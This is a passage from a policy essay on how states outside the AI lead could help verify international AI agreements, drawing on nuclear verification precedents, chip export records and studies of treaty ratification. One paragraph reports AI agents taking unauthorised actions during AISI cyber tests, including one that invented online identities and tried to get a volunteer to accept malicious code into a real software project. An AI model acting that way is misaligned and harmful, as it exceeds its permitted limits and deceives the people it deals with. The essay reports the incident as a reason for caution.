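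Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, because the developer has published its weights. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A state without access to the closed models could therefore learn roughly what they can do, several months late. AISI cautions that the comparison does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

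### Six possible roles

Testing is only one of the things that states outside the lead could do. The nuclear projects suggest several others:

| Role | Nuclear model | What a state would need | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help design verification equipment | The British and Norwegian information barrier | Engineers, steady funding and a willing partner in a leading state | Each additional partner slows the design |
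| Hold exercises with exchanged roles | Norway as host in 2008–09 | A small data centre and people to play both sides | The site may not resemble a frontier data centre |
| Observe inspections independently | VERTIC in the UK–Norway Initiative | Technical staff and freedom to publish | The host decides what observers see |
| Host a neutral testing site | The Belgian research centre at Mol | Secure computers and the developers' trust | Model weights would leave the developer's control |
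| Supply inspectors to an international body | The IAEA | Trained people and competitive pay | Inspectors may take useful knowledge home |
| Report on chip supply | Export reports under the IAEA's Additional Protocol | Customs and company records | Commercial secrecy and pressure from a leading state |

The last role gives these states the most influence, because some of them already hold the information it requires. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new AI treaty organisation that would continuously monitor data such as chip exports and electricity use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Suppose chipmakers report shipping 100,000 chips to a country that declares only 80,000. Inspectors would know to ask about the other 20,000, some of which may be broken, in storage or sold abroad.

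Such reports would miss chips that a leading state makes for itself, which is a large gap in China's case. China would also have reason to doubt the figures. The United States already presses its allies to restrict chip exports, so Beijing might see a Dutch or Taiwanese register as another part of American policy. The register would be more credible if it covered deliveries to both countries in the same detail.

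An exercise with the roles reversed would be cheaper and would not need a frontier developer to take part. The host could train a harmless model whose weights it did not mind losing, while American and Chinese inspectors tried to confirm what its chips were doing. In some rounds the host could hide a second training run to measure how often the inspectors detected it, which the UK–Norway exercises never did. The result would still be hard to apply to a site with a hundred times as many chips and a host determined to deceive.

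Joint design could give a state outside the lead a lasting role in inspections. For example, a country that both Washington and Beijing considered independent could own the third set of computers in Cankaya's plan for rerunning declared work. But it would probably have to buy the chips from a company in one of the leading states, and would then need to convince the other leading state that they had not been tampered with.

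Observers would not need to build anything, but they would need access, which carries risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, held workshops on outside evaluation of closed frontier models to gauge those risks, and developed a matrix that relates types of access to types of risk (RUSI 2026). A similar matrix could help a host and an observer decide in advance what the observer may see, as managed access rules do at a weapons plant.

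Hosting a neutral site for testing closed models is the least promising role for states outside the AI lead, because developers would have to trust a foreign host with their weights and trust the people running the tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests, in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI published an account of it and tightened its security. If a well-funded national institute can lose control of a test, a new site in a small country could too. Such a site would be better suited to testing open-weight models, trialling verification equipment and training inspectors.

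Those inspectors would be hard to keep. Leklem and Maheshwari report salaries of 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, compared with 500,000 to 3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. The chemical weapons body also limits staff to seven years of service, and loses expertise as a result. An AI inspectorate with the same pay and limit could end up training staff for the companies it inspects.

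### Would strict checks keep states out?

States outside the lead might hesitate to ask for strict inspections if they thought this would keep other countries from joining. Leklem and Maheshwari's article came out of a two-day research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University organised in April 2026, where two other teams studied this question. About 60 people, including arms control professionals and graduate students, took part and used the centre's database of past agreements.

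In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified, across 128 agreements. They used the number of verification mechanisms in each agreement as a rough measure of strictness. Stricter agreements had, if anything, a slightly smaller gap, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Dispute procedures and the choice between a bilateral and a multilateral treaty made no significant difference either. The team suspects that domestic politics matters more, citing the US Senate's rejection of the test-ban treaty in 1999.

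The result is mildly encouraging, but it covers only states that had already signed. Suppose a hundred states negotiate a treaty, half refuse to sign because of its strict inspections, and the other half all sign and ratify. The ratification gap would be zero even though the inspections had kept out 50 states. Negotiators also tend to drop provisions that important states would reject, so the strict treaties in the database may be the ones whose members never objected to inspection.

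The measurements are also rough. A count of mechanisms gives a short visit the same weight as permanent monitoring. The database put the gap for the nuclear prohibition treaty at 28 percent, but the United Nations figures the team also cites, 21 of 95 signatories, give 22 percent.

Branchereau, Boekestein and Kelly came closer to the original question. They built an index of strictness and compared it with both the number of states taking part and ratification. The abstract in the centre's conference programme describes this method but gives no result.

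AI could behave differently from weapons. Sánchez García and colleagues note that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. They add that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked Brussels to delay its AI law. They also cite an assessment that companies kept an average of just 53 percent of their voluntary commitments to the White House, which is an argument for checking compliance. An average over 128 agreements is also weak evidence about the United States and China, the two governments whose participation matters most, and a treaty with 150 members would achieve little without them.

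### No equivalent of Article VI

Non-nuclear-weapon states can cite the promise in Article VI of the NPT when they ask to take part in verification. No AI treaty contains a comparable promise that a country could cite when asking to inspect an American or Chinese data centre.

A state outside the AI lead can still argue that AI affects everyone. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* maintains that states expected to obey rules need a part in making them, and points out that the NPT and IAEA safeguards were meant for rivals as well as friends. This is a good reason to give other states a say in the rules, but it does not oblige a leading state to admit their inspectors. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July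 2026. They could speak there, but the meeting did not give them any inspection rights.

Proposals for an agreement differ on how much power these states should have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt to dangerous AI development, based on a coalition led by the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes letting an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when the risks are unacceptable. That would be a major increase in power for institutes like AISI, which currently cannot even require access to a model.

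The leading states may prefer to check each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), another product of the Uppsala sprint, examined 99 verification mechanisms in past agreements. The parties did the checking in 58 of 61 cases under bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties relied on an international body in nearly half of cases. Precedent suggests that if Washington and Beijing made a bilateral agreement, they would send American and Chinese inspectors.

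Agreements of that kind have also had the strongest checks. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on criteria such as depth of access and whether inspections were automatic. The three highest scores, between 54 and 59, went to nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. The paper attributes this to both sides having the same incentive to demand rigorous inspection and the same ability to insist on it. A state outside the AI lead has nothing similar to offer for inspection in return, just as Norway had no warheads to offer.

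But the fourth-highest score, 49, went to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which an international body inspected a single country. The Open Skies Treaty, which let more than 30 states fly over one another's territory, scored 36, above average for agreements on high-risk weapons. The team chose how much each factor counted, so small differences in score mean little. Still, these two cases show that checks can be fairly strong when most parties have no nuclear weapons or the inspectors come from an outside body.

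Involving outside states would also make an agreement between two rivals more credible to other governments. If American and Chinese inspectors approved each other's data centres, other governments would have to trust that the two had not agreed to overlook violations. International bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge-inspection mechanisms that Chennery and colleagues counted. However, Leklem and Maheshwari warn that states rarely demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that small states would not have to accuse large ones.

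Inspectors might still learn valuable information. Articles I and II of the NPT forbid giving or receiving help with making nuclear weapons, but states outside the AI lead have accepted no such limit on AI. A training method may also be easier to use than a warhead design, since a country with enough chips can try it immediately. War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance may expose valuable information, while hiding that information leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can exploit. Roles that rely on chip records or short, agreed results would carry less risk of exposure than roles that put foreign engineers inside a laboratory.

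### The time available

The UK–Norway Initiative ran for eight years and produced only a research instrument. An equally long AI project that began in January 2027 would finish in 2035. Some forecasters expect decisive advances in AI in 2027. Others expect them much later, but even if they came in 2032, the project would finish too late.

Frontier AI laboratories can also alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, according to Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. Rules for inspecting AI would need constant revision too. Leklem and Maheshwari observe that chemical weapons inspection procedures have largely held since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

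AI institutions have moved faster than the nuclear projects. Britain and Norway needed almost two years to get from their first planning meeting to their first exercise. AISI, founded in 2023, had published the results of a joint pre-release test with its American counterpart by November 2024. But AISI had willing companies and no treaty to comply with, so a project involving rivals would probably take longer.

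Some of the six roles could still begin within months. Countries that make chips or chip-making machines could agree on a common format for the export records they already keep, and a government could rehearse an inspection at a small data centre of its own. An international inspectorate would take years, because it would need a treaty, a budget and a staff. If the United States and China reached an agreement before then and wanted outside inspections, they would have to borrow inspectors from the national institutes.
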